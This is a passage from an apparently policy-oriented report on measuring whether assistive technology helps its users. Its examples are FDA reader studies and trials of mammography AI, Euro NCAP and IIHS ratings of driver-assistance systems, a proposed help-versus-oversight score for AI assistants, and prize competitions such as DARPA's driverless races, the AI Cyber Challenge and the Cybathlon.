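Lane proposes starting with a theory of change, an explicit account of how a standard is supposed to lead from inputs, through activities, outputs and outcomes, to its goal. For health records, the inputs were time from NIST's staff and the vendors, and the activities were workshops and rule-making. The outputs were the reporting format and the certification rule. The hoped-for outcome was that vendors would test their products on real users and fix the problems they found, and the goal was fewer injured patients. The 2015 study found that many vendors had not tested properly, a failure at the outcome stage that officials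 would have missed if they had counted only documents and certificates.

An evaluator also has to separate the standard's effect from other changes that happen at the same time. Lane recommends using a comparison group that the standard doesn't affect, and taking measurements before and after the standard begins. A regulator could arrange this cheaply by phasing in an assisted test, say for AI tools that suggest drug doses in the first year and for tools that summarise patients' notes in the second. If errors fell in the first group before they fell in the second, some of the improvement could be credited to the test.

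The expense need not be large. Lane writes that randomised trials can be extremely expensive but evaluations using existing data can be quite cheap. Hospitals already collect error reports. In a different setting, Lane cites a federal task force that recommended spending $5 million a year on outside evaluation of a national AI research facility. That is a little over 1% of the facility's proposed budget, which was $2.6 billion over six years.

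## Regulators: testing radiologists with and without software

Vendors of health records software had to report a usability test, but they never had to show that their products improved doctors' performance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does ask for this from makers of computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on a medical image for a doctor to examine. Before the FDA clears a program that looks for breast cancer, lung nodules or tooth decay, a federal regulation requires evidence that the program improves the performance of the people who read the images.

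The evidence is a measure of uplift: the radiologists' accuracy with the software minus their accuracy without it.

### How a reader study works

FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the current version of guidance that dates from 2012, recommends a way to produce this evidence. Several radiologists read the same large set of images, which statisticians call a multiple-reader, multiple-case study. If the radiologist can consult the software at any time while reading, the study usually runs as a crossover:

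1. The manufacturer collects images from patients whose true condition a biopsy or later examination has established. It may include a much higher share of cancers than a clinic would see.
2. It recruits radiologists who resemble the product's future users and trains them on separate images. Doctors who helped to establish the right answers can't take part.
3. It splits the images at random into groups A and B. In the first session, the radiologists read group A without the software and group B with it.
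4. At least four weeks later, when they should have forgotten the images, they read A with the software and B without it.
5. For each image, the radiologist decides whether to recall the patient for more tests, and then rates how suspicious the image looks, for example from 0 to 100.

Swapping the groups cancels any difference between the two sessions, much as the Latin square cancelled differences between searchers in TREC.

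When software is meant only as a second opinion, the radiologist reads each image unaided and looks at the software's marks immediately afterwards. This is quicker, but a radiologist who expects help may report too little on the first reading, which exaggerates the software's effect. The FDA suggests omitting the second reading for some randomly chosen images and telling the radiologist which ones only after the first reading.

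The guidance also addresses the reuse of test data, which helped to ruin SWE-bench Verified. A company that tests successive versions on the same images may gradually tune its software to them, even by accident. The FDA therefore prefers new images for each new version. A company that wants to reuse old ones should draw them at random from a growing collection, limit how often each can appear, recruit new radiologists and let its developers see only summary results.

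### The area under the curve

The decisions in step 5 yield two figures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with cancer whom the radiologist recalls, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom she doesn't recall. Sensitivity alone is a poor target because she can raise it just by recalling more people.

The ratings get around this. Suppose a radiologist rates three images with cancer and four without:

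| | Images with cancer | Images without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Without software | 80, 55, 30 | 60, 40, 20, 10 |
| With software | 85, 65, 30 | 60, 40, 20, 10 |

Without the software, if she recalls everyone rated above 50, she catches two of the three cancers and recalls one of the four healthy patients. If she lowers the cutoff to 25, she catches all three cancers but recalls two healthy patients. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy patients recalled, for every possible cutoff. The area under it is 1 for a perfect reader and about 0.5 for one who guesses.

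The area is also the chance that a random image with cancer gets a higher rating than a random image without it, so moving the bar doesn't change the area. The example has 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one image with cancer and one without. The image with cancer has the higher rating in 9 of the 12 pairs without the software (0.75) and in 10 with it (0.83), so the uplift is 0.08.

The study's main result is the average gain across all the radiologists, with a margin of error that accounts for differences between radiologists as well as between images. Suppose the true gain varies from one radiologist to the next with a standard deviation of 0.04. With four radiologists, that variation alone creates a margin of error of about 0.04, however many images they read. With 16 radiologists, that margin falls to about 0.02.

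One experiment shows why the area under the ROC curve is a better guide than sensitivity. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) from 120 women. All the mammograms had been passed as normal at screening, but 31 of the women developed cancer before their next one. With software, the radiologists identified 42.1% of the cancers, compared with 32.2% without it, but they also recalled 23.9% of the other women, compared with 16.9%. If ratings for the two groups of women follow bell curves of equal width, both results lie on almost the same ROC curve, with an area of about 0.64. On that assumption, the software made radiologists more willing to recall women but hardly better at telling which ones had cancer.

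### Mammography software in routine use

The FDA approved the first detection software for mammograms in 1998. In *Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography*, Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007) studied 43 American screening centres, seven of which adopted the software between 1998 and 2002. The data covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women, of whom 2,351 were diagnosed with cancer within a year of screening.

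After the seven centres adopted the software, their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, NEJM Clinician reports. This means they recalled 30 more of every 1,000 healthy women. The share of recalled women who had cancer fell from 4.1% to 3.2%. Fenton and colleagues found no improvement in overall accuracy.

Other researchers disagreed with the unfavourable results. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a 2008 study by Gromet's group in which single readers found a larger share of cancers with the software and recalled only slightly more women. Critics of the unfavourable results could also point out that radiologists were still learning to use the software and that most mammograms were still on film.

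*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) answered both objections. It used digital mammograms of 323,973 women, taken from 2003 to 2009 and read by 271 radiologists at 66 centres.

| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
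| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results. Radiologists using it found more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ (1.2 per 1,000, against 0.9 without it), an early form of cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue, but they found invasive cancers no more often.

Among 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result. These radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms unaided, which would include about 230 cancers at the study's overall cancer rate. The six-point difference therefore amounts to roughly 15 women. The study also didn't assign the software at random. The safer conclusion is that the software didn't help and may have done harm.

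### Why the software disappointed

The history of mammography software is weaker evidence against reader studies than it first appears, partly because much of the early evidence wasn't assistive. According to Lehman and colleagues, the early studies in favour of the software measured how many cancers it marked on selected mammograms, which is an autonomy score. Reader studies had more mixed results. As of 2015, the largest recent one on digital mammograms had found that the software had no effect on radiologists' interpretations, which is close to what happened in clinics.

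Even a good reader study differs from clinical practice. In the experiment with 19 radiologists, 26% of the women had cancer, compared with about 1% in Lehman's data. The FDA warns that readers may behave differently because they notice that a study contains many cancers or know that no patient's treatment depends on their answer.

The rarity of cancer also makes the software's marks less useful. The most optimistic estimate that Lehman and colleagues cite is a 20% increase in sensitivity, or about one extra cancer detected for every 1,000 women. To find that cancer, a radiologist would have to act on one correct mark and dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false ones. A reader study that includes many cancers has fewer false marks for each correct one, which makes the software look more helpful than it will be in screening.

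How much radiologists rely on the marks can also change. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study in which radiologists were less likely to judge a visible lesion abnormal if the software had not marked it. Radiologists are supposed to read the image first and then check the marks, but on a busy day they may start with the marks. A study's supervisor can enforce the correct order more easily than a clinic can.

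American insurers paid clinics extra for using the software whether or not its marks helped anyone, so neither the clinics nor the manufacturer had much financial reason to find out if they did. In 2001, radiologists used the software on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare increased its payment for it in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. The cost passed $400 million a year.

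In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, a commentary on Lehman's results, Fenton, who led the 2007 study, urged Congress to end Medicare's payments for the software. He also argued that society should not invest broadly in new medical technologies until large studies had proved their value in practice. But he acknowledged, in a passage Pillar quotes, that digital images may have improved so much that they hid any benefit from the software.

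### The MASAI trial

Newer software did much better in the MASAI trial, which tested a different way of working. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, according to Lund University, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) summarises the early results, in which the arrangement reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% and increased the number of cancers found by 29%. ecancer reports that the false-positive rate did not rise.

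Finding more cancers isn't necessarily better for patients, because some of the extra ones might never have caused trouble. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which are missed at a screening and diagnosed before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. If AI support finds dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers.

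HealthDay (2026) reports that the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cancers compared with 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though news reports described it as a 12% reduction. The trial's formal conclusion was that AI support was not worse than double reading by more than a preset margin. Researchers would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction.

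"No worse" is still an impressive result when radiologists do 44% less reading. In Haupt and Brynjolfsson's production function, the Swedish programme kept output (Y) at least as high while cutting labour (L) by almost half. A standard reader study would have missed most of this benefit, because it has the same radiologists read every image with and without the software. MASAI tested the whole screening programme, including the rule for allocating radiologists' attention.

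This also limits what other countries can learn from the trial. In the control group, two radiologists read each exam, and AuntMinnie quotes Gromet as saying that most American practices can't afford double reading. An American clinic that already uses one reader has no second reading to save, so it would need a trial that compared one radiologist with and without the AI system.

### Software that decides alone

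A reader study is the wrong test for software that works without a human reader. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Vara, a Berlin company that makes breast screening software, calls it the first autonomous AI in diagnostic imaging. The relevant evidence for such a device is its own sensitivity and specificity, measured against a reliable diagnosis. This autonomy benchmark is appropriate because a clinic with no eye specialist might otherwise offer no examination.

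In September 2026, Vara received a certificate under the EU's medical device rules for software that can report a mammogram as normal without a radiologist looking at it. The certificate applies only to images the system classes as clearly normal, and only in organised screening (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). At least one radiologist must read every other image. About 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so the software could save radiologists a lot of work.

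Vara's best-known evidence is a company-funded study of radiologists using its software. According to MedTech Dive, the study covered more than 460,000 women and found a higher cancer detection rate with AI support than with ordinary double reading by radiologists. Constantin points out that the new certificate permits a different mode of use. A radiologist working with the software may catch cancers that it would have marked as normal. A good assistive score therefore doesn't establish that the software is safe alone, so a regulator needs to test each mode separately.

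Vara attributes the certificate mainly to its monitoring system, which tracks recall rates, cancer detection and equipment changes at each site, and returns the site to full human reading if these move outside set limits. Monitoring can catch problems that a test before sale would miss, because performance can change with new machines or patients. But missed cancers take up to two years to appear. At the Swedish rate of 1.76 per 1,000, a site that screens 10,000 women would have about 18 interval cancers on average, and the number could range from 10 to 26 by chance, so detecting a moderate increase would require combined data from many sites.

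The FDA has moved more slowly. Ridley reports in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* that two American radiologists' societies asked it to hold off on autonomous AI, including programs that identify normal images. Later, in April 2026, the agency rejected a petition from the developer Harrison.ai that would have let some companies sell new detection, diagnosis and triage software without a review of each product. Among the agency's reasons, according to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, was that over several years it had put every application in one category on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of those applications came from manufacturers that had already won approval for a similar product.

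The petition also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less safe or effective. The FDA disagreed, because a doctor looking at a suspicious mammogram often can't know whether the software is right until after a biopsy. This is a good argument for controlled tests in general, because people who use a tool every day may still be unable to tell whether it helps them.

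Other FDA decisions have favored software that does more of the radiologist's work. The agency gave "breakthrough" status to an Aidoc program that drafts reports on chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026) and, in November, to a similar program from Harrison.ai, whose petition it had refused (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The status gives a company closer contact with FDA reviewers and a faster review, but not permission to sell the program.

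Software that drafts reports will need a broader assistive test than software that marks images. A draft may cover the heart, lungs and bones in one paragraph, and the radiologist may accept a false statement or miss an omission. A suitable reader study would plant false statements and omissions in some drafts and count how many the radiologists corrected. It would also record their time, since a draft saves no time if checking it takes as long as writing a report.

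### Adding a test after approval

A reader study before sale can keep out software that doesn't help even attentive radiologists with proper training. It can't determine how clinics will use a product or what insurers will reward. The FDA accepts that a full trial in clinics may be impractical for a manufacturer when the disease is rare, because the trial needs so many patients.

An insurer is in a better position to run a randomised trial after approval. Medicare could have begun in 2002 by paying for mammography software at half the centres in Lehman's registries, chosen at random. The registries already linked mammograms to cancer records, so nobody would have had to recruit patients or radiologists. The trial would have needed about 105,000 mammograms in each group to test the optimistic claim of a 20% gain, from 4.1 to 4.9 cancers found per 1,000 mammograms. The registries recorded 5.2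 million mammograms between 2002 and 2012, or more than 400,000 a year. Results from the same centre tend to be similar, which would have raised the number needed, but Medicare could probably have had an answer within two or three years, before most clinics had bought the software.

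## Consumer ratings: scoring driver assistance in cars

A rating body can only publish a score and hope that customers notice. It can't keep a product off the market, as the FDA can, or refuse to pay for it, as Medicare can. Euro NCAP, a European organisation that tests new cars, has published crash safety ratings since 1997.

Carmakers design for Euro NCAP's tests even though the law doesn't require them to. Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026) announced the biggest overhaul of the tests in more than a decade. BMW's iX3 and the Chinese-made Zeekr 7GT, among the first cars to face the new tests, both earned the full five stars. Carmakers in the United States have also changed their products without a legal order. Twenty of them promised to fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all new vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic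 braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have done so.

Since 2020 Euro NCAP has also graded partial automation, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver remains responsible and must watch the road. These grades are closer to an assistive metric than the crash ratings are, because they depend partly on how well the car keeps its driver involved.

### The balance rule

Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway Assist Systems* (2020) sets out three scores, each worth up to 100 points:

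- **Vehicle assistance (A)** covers how well the car adapts to speed limits, keeps its distance from other traffic and stays in its lane. In one test the car approaches a stationary dummy car at up to 130 km/h.
- **Driver engagement (E)** has four parts worth 25 points each: what the manufacturer tells customers, how clearly the car shows what the system is doing, how the car monitors the driver, and how well it shares the steering.
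- **Safety backup (B)** covers what happens when a sensor fails, the driver stops responding or a collision is imminent.

The total is

min(A, E) + B

so a car gets credit for assistance only up to the level of its engagement score. A total of 160 earns the grade Very Good, 140 earns Good, 120 Moderate and 100 Entry.

The steering test imitates a driver avoiding a pothole. At 72 km/h, the tester turns the wheel slightly one way and then the other over four seconds, and measures how much extra force this takes when the assistance is on. The car earns most of the marks if it keeps assisting throughout and then returns to the middle of the lane. It earns half of those marks if the assistance cuts out but resumes on its own, and none if the driver has to switch it back on.

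### Tesla and its rivals in 2020

Three of the first ten cars show how much the rule matters. Their scores come from Euro NCAP's *Tesla Model 3 Autopilot*, *BMW 3 Series Driving Assistant Professional* and *Mercedes-Benz GLE Active Distance Assist DISTRONIC with Active Steering Assist* (all 2020).

| | Tesla Model 3 | BMW 3 Series | Mercedes GLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle assistance | 91.7 | 82.4 | 86.9 |
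| Driver engagement | 36.5 | 83.0 | 85.0 |
| Lower of the two | 36.5 | 82.4 | 85.0 |
| Safety backup | 95.0 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| Total | 131.5 | 172.4 | 174.5 |
| Grade | Moderate | Very Good | Very Good |

The Tesla had the highest assistance and backup scores of the three cars, and it would have led with 186.7 points if only those two scores had counted. If Euro NCAP had averaged assistance and engagement, the Tesla would have reached 159.1, less than a point short of the top grade. Under the balance rule, its assistance score could have been 55 points lower without changing its total.

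The Tesla trailed the BMW by 46.5 points on engagement. Of that gap, 23 points came from sharing the steering, where the Tesla scored zero because its system resisted the driver and then switched itself off. Another 15 came from the name "Autopilot" and advertising that suggested full automation, and 8.5 came from the status displays. Euro NCAP (2020) called the system "more authoritarian than cooperative". Similarly, Matthew Avery of Thatcham, a British car-testing centre, told Autocar Professional in *Euro NCAP’s New Assisted Driving Grading to reduce safety tech confusion* that the Tesla, unlike the BMW, could feel as if it was doing all the driving.

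### When more help makes driving worse

Suppose a car handles a share a of the hazards it meets, and the driver deals with a share d of the rest. The share that nobody handles is

(1 − a)(1 − d)

Car X handles 900 of every 1,000 hazards. Its driver has to step in often and deals with 90 of the other 100, so 10 go unhandled. Car Y handles 980, but its driver has grown used to doing nothing and deals with only 6 of the other 20, so 14 go unhandled. Car Y's system is better, but people crash more often in it. Radiologists who relied on their software's marks faced the same danger.

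The balance rule would mark car Y down, as long as the engagement score tracked the driver's attention. But the rule doesn't account for how rarely a car fails. If car Y's maker improved it to handle 995 hazards instead of 980, only 3 or 4 would go unhandled, even with the same bored driver. Car Y would then be the safer choice, but its grade would not improve.

### The American ratings

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit that tests vehicles, published narrower ratings in March 2024. It rated 14 systems only on their safeguards against misuse and inattention, not on how well they drive. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) describes the tests, and IIHS lists each system's ratings in seven areas.

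| Area | Main requirements | Systems rated good |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Notice if the driver looks away or has no hands free | 0 |
| Attention reminders | Two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, and a third kind or a slowdown within 20 | 4 |
| Emergency procedures | Slow down within 35 seconds, call for help and stay off for the rest of the drive | 1 |
| Lane changes | Driver starts or confirms each one | 12 |
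| Moving off after a stop | Automatic only after a short stop, with the driver looking at the road | 7 |
| Shared steering | Stay on when the driver steers within the lane | 11 |
| Safety features | Work only with seat belt fastened and emergency braking and lane departure prevention on | 3 |

Engineers tested driver monitoring by covering the camera lens, hiding the driver's face, looking down and taking their hands off the wheel. In cars that allow hands-free driving, they also held a foam block about the size of a phone. The car should have refused to start the automation or sounded an alert each time, but no system passed every test.

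Overall, one system was acceptable (Lexus Teammate), two were marginal (GM's Super Cruise and one of Nissan's) and 11 were poor. The results don't support a simple trade-off between capability and safety, since Lexus's hands-free system did better than its more basic one, while Nissan's did worse. When the Lexus test driver looked away while holding the foam block, Teammate sounded an alert after four seconds and began slowing the car after 16.

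Euro NCAP and IIHS sometimes disagree. Euro NCAP gave the Mercedes GLE the highest total of the three 2020 cars in the table above, but IIHS gave a poor rating to a system of the same name in the 2022–23 C-Class. The software may have changed in between, but the scoring also differs. Euro NCAP applies its balance rule between assistance and engagement, while within engagement it adds up the points. The GLE had no camera to watch the driver and scored only 10 out of 25 for monitoring, but full marks for its handbook, displays and steering made up for this. IIHS rated the C-Class poor for attention reminders, which good steering could not offset.

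Euro NCAP and IIHS also disagree about how driver assistance should work in traffic jams. In 2020 Euro NCAP gave Tesla full marks for a system that moved off automatically after a stop, using sensors to check for obstacles. IIHS rated Tesla's systems poor in this area because they could move off while the driver was looking elsewhere. Only a study of drivers could settle whether the feature helps them or encourages them to stop paying attention, and neither rating includes one.

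### What carmakers changed

IIHS expected rapid improvement because it considered the fixes readily available and thought some might need only a software update. Some updates were already under way, and both Tesla systems in the test used software from before a recall in December 2023. But the IIHS table still listed the same 14 systems in January 2026, so it can't show whether the newer versions are better.

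Euro NCAP's grades cover a longer period. Its *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025) gives results for nine cars, four of which were graded Very Good. One of the four was the Renault 5, a small car, whereas Renault's Clio received only an Entry grade in 2020. Volvo received a Moderate grade in both years, with different models.

Tesla also stayed at Moderate. Euro NCAP's *Tesla Model S* (2018) had already criticised the name Autopilot and the risk of over-reliance. Seven years later Euro NCAP made the same complaints about a newer Model S, whose steering still resisted the driver and then switched off. Testers credited the car for shutting off the assistance after repeated warnings, but it still didn't use its cabin camera to monitor the driver. Its score for balanced assistance was 30%, compared with 36% for the Model 3 in 2020. Part of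 the drop may reflect a harder test, because Euro NCAP extended its monitoring requirements in 2024, according to RoadSafe's *Euro NCAP releases Assisted Highway Driving Gradings*.

A poor grade did Tesla little harm. Euro NCAP published the grades separately from its star ratings and named the Model 3 and Model Y among its best cars of 2025. IIHS also kept its ratings of automation safeguards separate from its safety awards. The Model Y won IIHS's top award in September 2026, and the criteria in *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) cover crash tests, headlights and emergency braking but not automation safeguards.

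Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems* (2026) now connects the two. A car that offers partial automation gets no points for driver monitoring in its star rating unless it earns at least half the marks for monitoring the driver and at least half for sharing the steering. The protocol also makes monitoring points harder to earn. Up to 20 of the 25 now depend on detecting long distractions, repeated glances away and phone use. That limit includes a bonus for shutting the assistance off after three distractions in half an hour. A car that checks only the steering wheel can earn at most 5. The Tesla, BMW and Mercedes in the 2020 table each scored 10 under easier rules, so all three would have missed the new minimum.

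BMW has moved toward the new rule. The 2020 3 Series had a cabin camera, but the monitoring Euro NCAP tested didn't use it. Euro NCAP's *BMW iX3* (2026) reports that the newer car's monitoring scores well for both distraction and impairment. Whether BMW did this because of the ratings is unknown.

### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

Michiel van Ratingen, Euro NCAP's secretary general, said in 2020 that assisted driving had enormous benefits because it reduced fatigue and encouraged safe driving. IIHS says there is no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer, and calls it a convenience feature. Even Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving gradings* describes it as a "comfort system".

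Neither rating measures uplift, because neither organisation compares crashes with and without the system. Insurers could make that comparison from their claims records. If partial automation cut crashes by 10%, confirming the reduction would take roughly 1,400 crashes in each group, which is far too many for a test track but not for a large insurer. The insurer would also need to know whether the system was on at the time of each crash, and to adjust for differences between people who pay extra for assistance and people who don't.

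Without such evidence, a Very Good grade shows only that a car has features that ought to keep a driver attentive, not that its drivers are attentive or crash less.

### Features, warnings and driverless cars

Testers can check for a feature much more easily than they can measure attention, so carmakers have a reason to add the feature without making drivers more attentive. Tesla could have earned 10 more points in 2020 by replacing "Autopilot" with a name that included the word "assist". That would have lifted the Model 3 from Moderate to Good with no change to the car. A misleading name may well do harm, but a new one probably would not have made drivers that much more attentive. A rating body could check whether drivers are attentive by recording where a sample of ordinary owners look while the system is on.

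Monitoring can also irritate drivers, who may then try to defeat it or stop using the system. The 2026 protocol partly allows for this by letting a car with its assistance on wait up to 50% longer in simple traffic before warning a distracted driver, for example 4.5 seconds instead of 3. In more demanding conditions, the warning has to come as early as it would without assistance. Drivers can't switch off the monitoring and keep the assistance, so some may give up the assistance, but IIHS's view of the evidence is that they lose only some convenience.

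A company that wants to remove the driver has less reason to care about the scale. The balance rule gives no credit for a driverless car's capability, since the car's engagement score could be zero. IIHS reports that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers do. But driverless cars need a different test, just as Vara's software did when it began to report mammograms without a radiologist. Euro NCAP's scale is for cars whose drivers are still responsible, and a company can't fairly claim credit for a driverless car while it leaves the driver to deal with the failures.

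### A two-part score for an AI assistant

An equivalent score for an AI assistant would compare the amount of help it gives with how well its users catch its mistakes. Both would have to be measured in trials with people, because users may not read the warnings an assistant displays or the sources it cites.

The two parts also need comparable scales, or the choice of units will decide which one limits the score. One possible measure of help is the share of the available improvement that users achieve:

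H = 100 × (Y₁ − Y₀) / (100 − Y₀)

where Y₀ and Y₁ are the percentages of cases that people get right without and with the assistant. For oversight, the tester could plant the same mistakes in every product's output and calculate

V = 100 × (c − f)

where c is the share of planted mistakes that users catch and f is the share of sound answers they wrongly reject. Subtracting f stops a product from scoring well by making its users suspicious of everything.

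Suppose junior lawyers review contracts correctly 60% of the time on their own, and try two assistants.

| | Correct with assistant | Help (H) | Mistakes caught | Sound answers rejected | Oversight (V) | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant P | 90% | 75 | 40% | 5% | 35 | 35 |
| Assistant Q | 84% | 60 | 75% | 10% | 65 | 60 |

Q wins under the balance rule, although P's users get more contracts right. This ranking is arguably fair. If one contract in 500 contains a disastrous mistake, an ordinary trial of 600 contracts will include about one, so the 90% figure is almost no evidence of how P's users would handle such mistakes. Testers can get that evidence by planting mistakes, much as reader studies include extra cancers.

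But the rule can favour caution too strongly. Per 10,000 contracts, P's users get 600 more right than Q's. If both assistants make a disastrous mistake in one contract in 500, there will be 20 such mistakes, of which Q's users will catch 15 and P's users 8. Q is therefore the better choice only if missing a disaster costs more than about 86 times as much as an ordinary error. That could easily be true for a merger but is unlikely for a routine lease. A rating body should publish H and V alongside the combined grade, so that buyers who know what their mistakes cost can weigh them differently.

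A backup score could cover users who approve everything without reading it. Testers could simulate such a user and count how often the assistant sends money, deletes files or emails a client without stopping for confirmation. This part needs no human participants, so a laboratory could rerun it after every update.

Euro NCAP has already faced the problem of updates, since Tesla can change Autopilot remotely at any time. Euro NCAP's 2020 results for the Model 3 list the software version tested. A rating for an AI assistant should also specify the version tested, and it should lapse when the developer replaces the model, unless a smaller repeat trial confirms it. The rating should count towards the headline score customers look at first, as Euro NCAP's monitoring requirement has done only since 2026.

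## Prize competitions: driverless races and human-machine teams

A prize giver can describe something nobody can do yet and pay only when somebody does it, whereas a rating body scores products that companies already sell. The prize giver also has to decide who performs the task, and two of the best-known prizes in AI barred people from taking part in it.

### Races without drivers

In its defence act for 2001, Congress set the US military a goal of making a third of its operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. According to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*, more than a decade of military funding had produced only a few slow, clumsy prototypes by 2002. DARPA, the military research agency that had asked for TREC's document collection, tried a prize instead. It offered $1 million for the vehicle that drove itself fastest across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert,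 provided it finished in under ten hours.

DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) records that 106 teams applied and 15 qualified, two of which withdrew before the start. The best vehicle got 7.4 miles before it caught on a bank of earth. Another flipped at its first right-angled turn, and a third became tangled in wire. Nobody won, so DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race 19 months later.

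This time 195 teams applied. DARPA revealed the 132-mile route two hours before the start. Of the 23 vehicles that set off, 22 went farther than any vehicle had in 2004, and five finished, four of them within the time limit. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes.

The rules required each vehicle to drive itself at all times, with no people or animals on board. According to DARPA (2006), every vehicle in the race was mechanically capable of finishing at a fairly high speed. A competent driver could therefore probably have completed the course in most of them. The ban on drivers created nearly all the difficulty, so the teams worked on sensors and on software that could tell firm ground from soft sand.

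Congress had asked for "unmanned remotely controlled technology", which could include a truck that a soldier steers over a video link, so the race could have been for remote operators instead. That would have pushed the same engineers towards better cameras, displays and radio links. Stanford's team hoped its work would improve driver assistance, but the rules did not reward that.

DARPA's *Rules* for 2004 promised no government contract, but some of the technology was used anyway. The truck maker Oshkosh, whose vehicle finished fifth in 2005, applied what it had learned to an unmanned version of a military cargo truck, which it demonstrated to the army three months later. R&D World traces today's robotaxis partly to the congressional goal that led to the races.

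### Software repair without programmers

DARPA applied the same rule to computer security in the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Each team built a system to find and repair flaws in open-source software. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, report that the contest narrowed 42 teams to seven finalists, whose systems then ran for about 143 hours without help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in copies of real programs. Together the systems found 54 and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18 of these, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25.

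The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million of the $29.5 million that DARPA had set aside for the whole competition (DARPA, 2024).

The organisers chose scoring weights to reflect how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste. A system earned up to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to 6 for a repair. It could gain 7 points by correctly linking its findings about one flaw, or lose 7 by linking them wrongly. No developers used the submissions during the final, so the weights were informed guesses rather than measurements of how much the submissions would help.

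A repair can also pass every automatic test and still be wrong. Experts reviewed the top two teams' repairs and rejected 16% and 21% of them. Some of the faulty repairs in Zhang and colleagues' own experiments stopped a crash without fixing its cause, and one made an image program produce the wrong colours. A programmer who relies on such a system has to catch these mistakes, and the final did not test whether programmers could.

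The ban on human help shaped the engineering as well. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to reliability. Two strong teams stopped scoring partway through, probably after one large program filled their disks with about a terabyte of files. An engineer might have cleared the disks in minutes, but the rules strictly prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), one of the two teams. Trail of Bits still came second. A system that used standard techniques but never broke down would have finished in the top three. That kind of reliability is much more valuable in a product that runs unattended overnight than in one that a programmer supervises.

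All seven finalists agreed to release their systems as open-source software, and DARPA added $1.4 million in prizes for putting them to use. DARPA put the average cost of a successful submission at $152. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this figure covers computing and model fees, which came to $359,000 across all the teams. The figure leaves out two years of development and the time a maintainer would spend checking the results. Zhang and colleagues add that the systems ran on large cloud clusters, whereas a small software project needs something cheap that runs on one machine.

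### The Cybathlon

The Swiss university ETH Zurich founded the Cybathlon in 2013 because people often abandon assistive devices that engineers designed without consulting them. In each race, a person with a disability, called the pilot, uses a device to do a series of tasks, mostly from daily life. In *How the CYBATHLON Competition Has Advanced Assistive Technologies*, Jaeger, de Souza Baptista and colleagues (2023) count 62 entries at the first event in 2016. Its six races included one for powered wheelchairs, one for artificial arms and one in which pilots controlled a computer game with their brain signals.

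The Swiss Times' *67 teams from 24 countries at the ETH Zurich Cybathlon* (2024) reports that the 2024 event had eight races, including new ones for visual aids and assistance robots. Smithsonian Magazine's *Bionic 'Pilots' Compete for the Gold at the Cybathlon* describes a robot task from a warm-up event, in which the pilot used a mouthpiece to direct a four-legged robot to open a mailbox and take out a package.

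The organisers make the tasks harder once pilots have mastered them. They publish the rule book several years ahead, including the size and position of each object, so teams know exactly what to work on. Teams can also tune a device to a particular doorway or shelf, so a good result may overstate how well the device would work in somebody's home.

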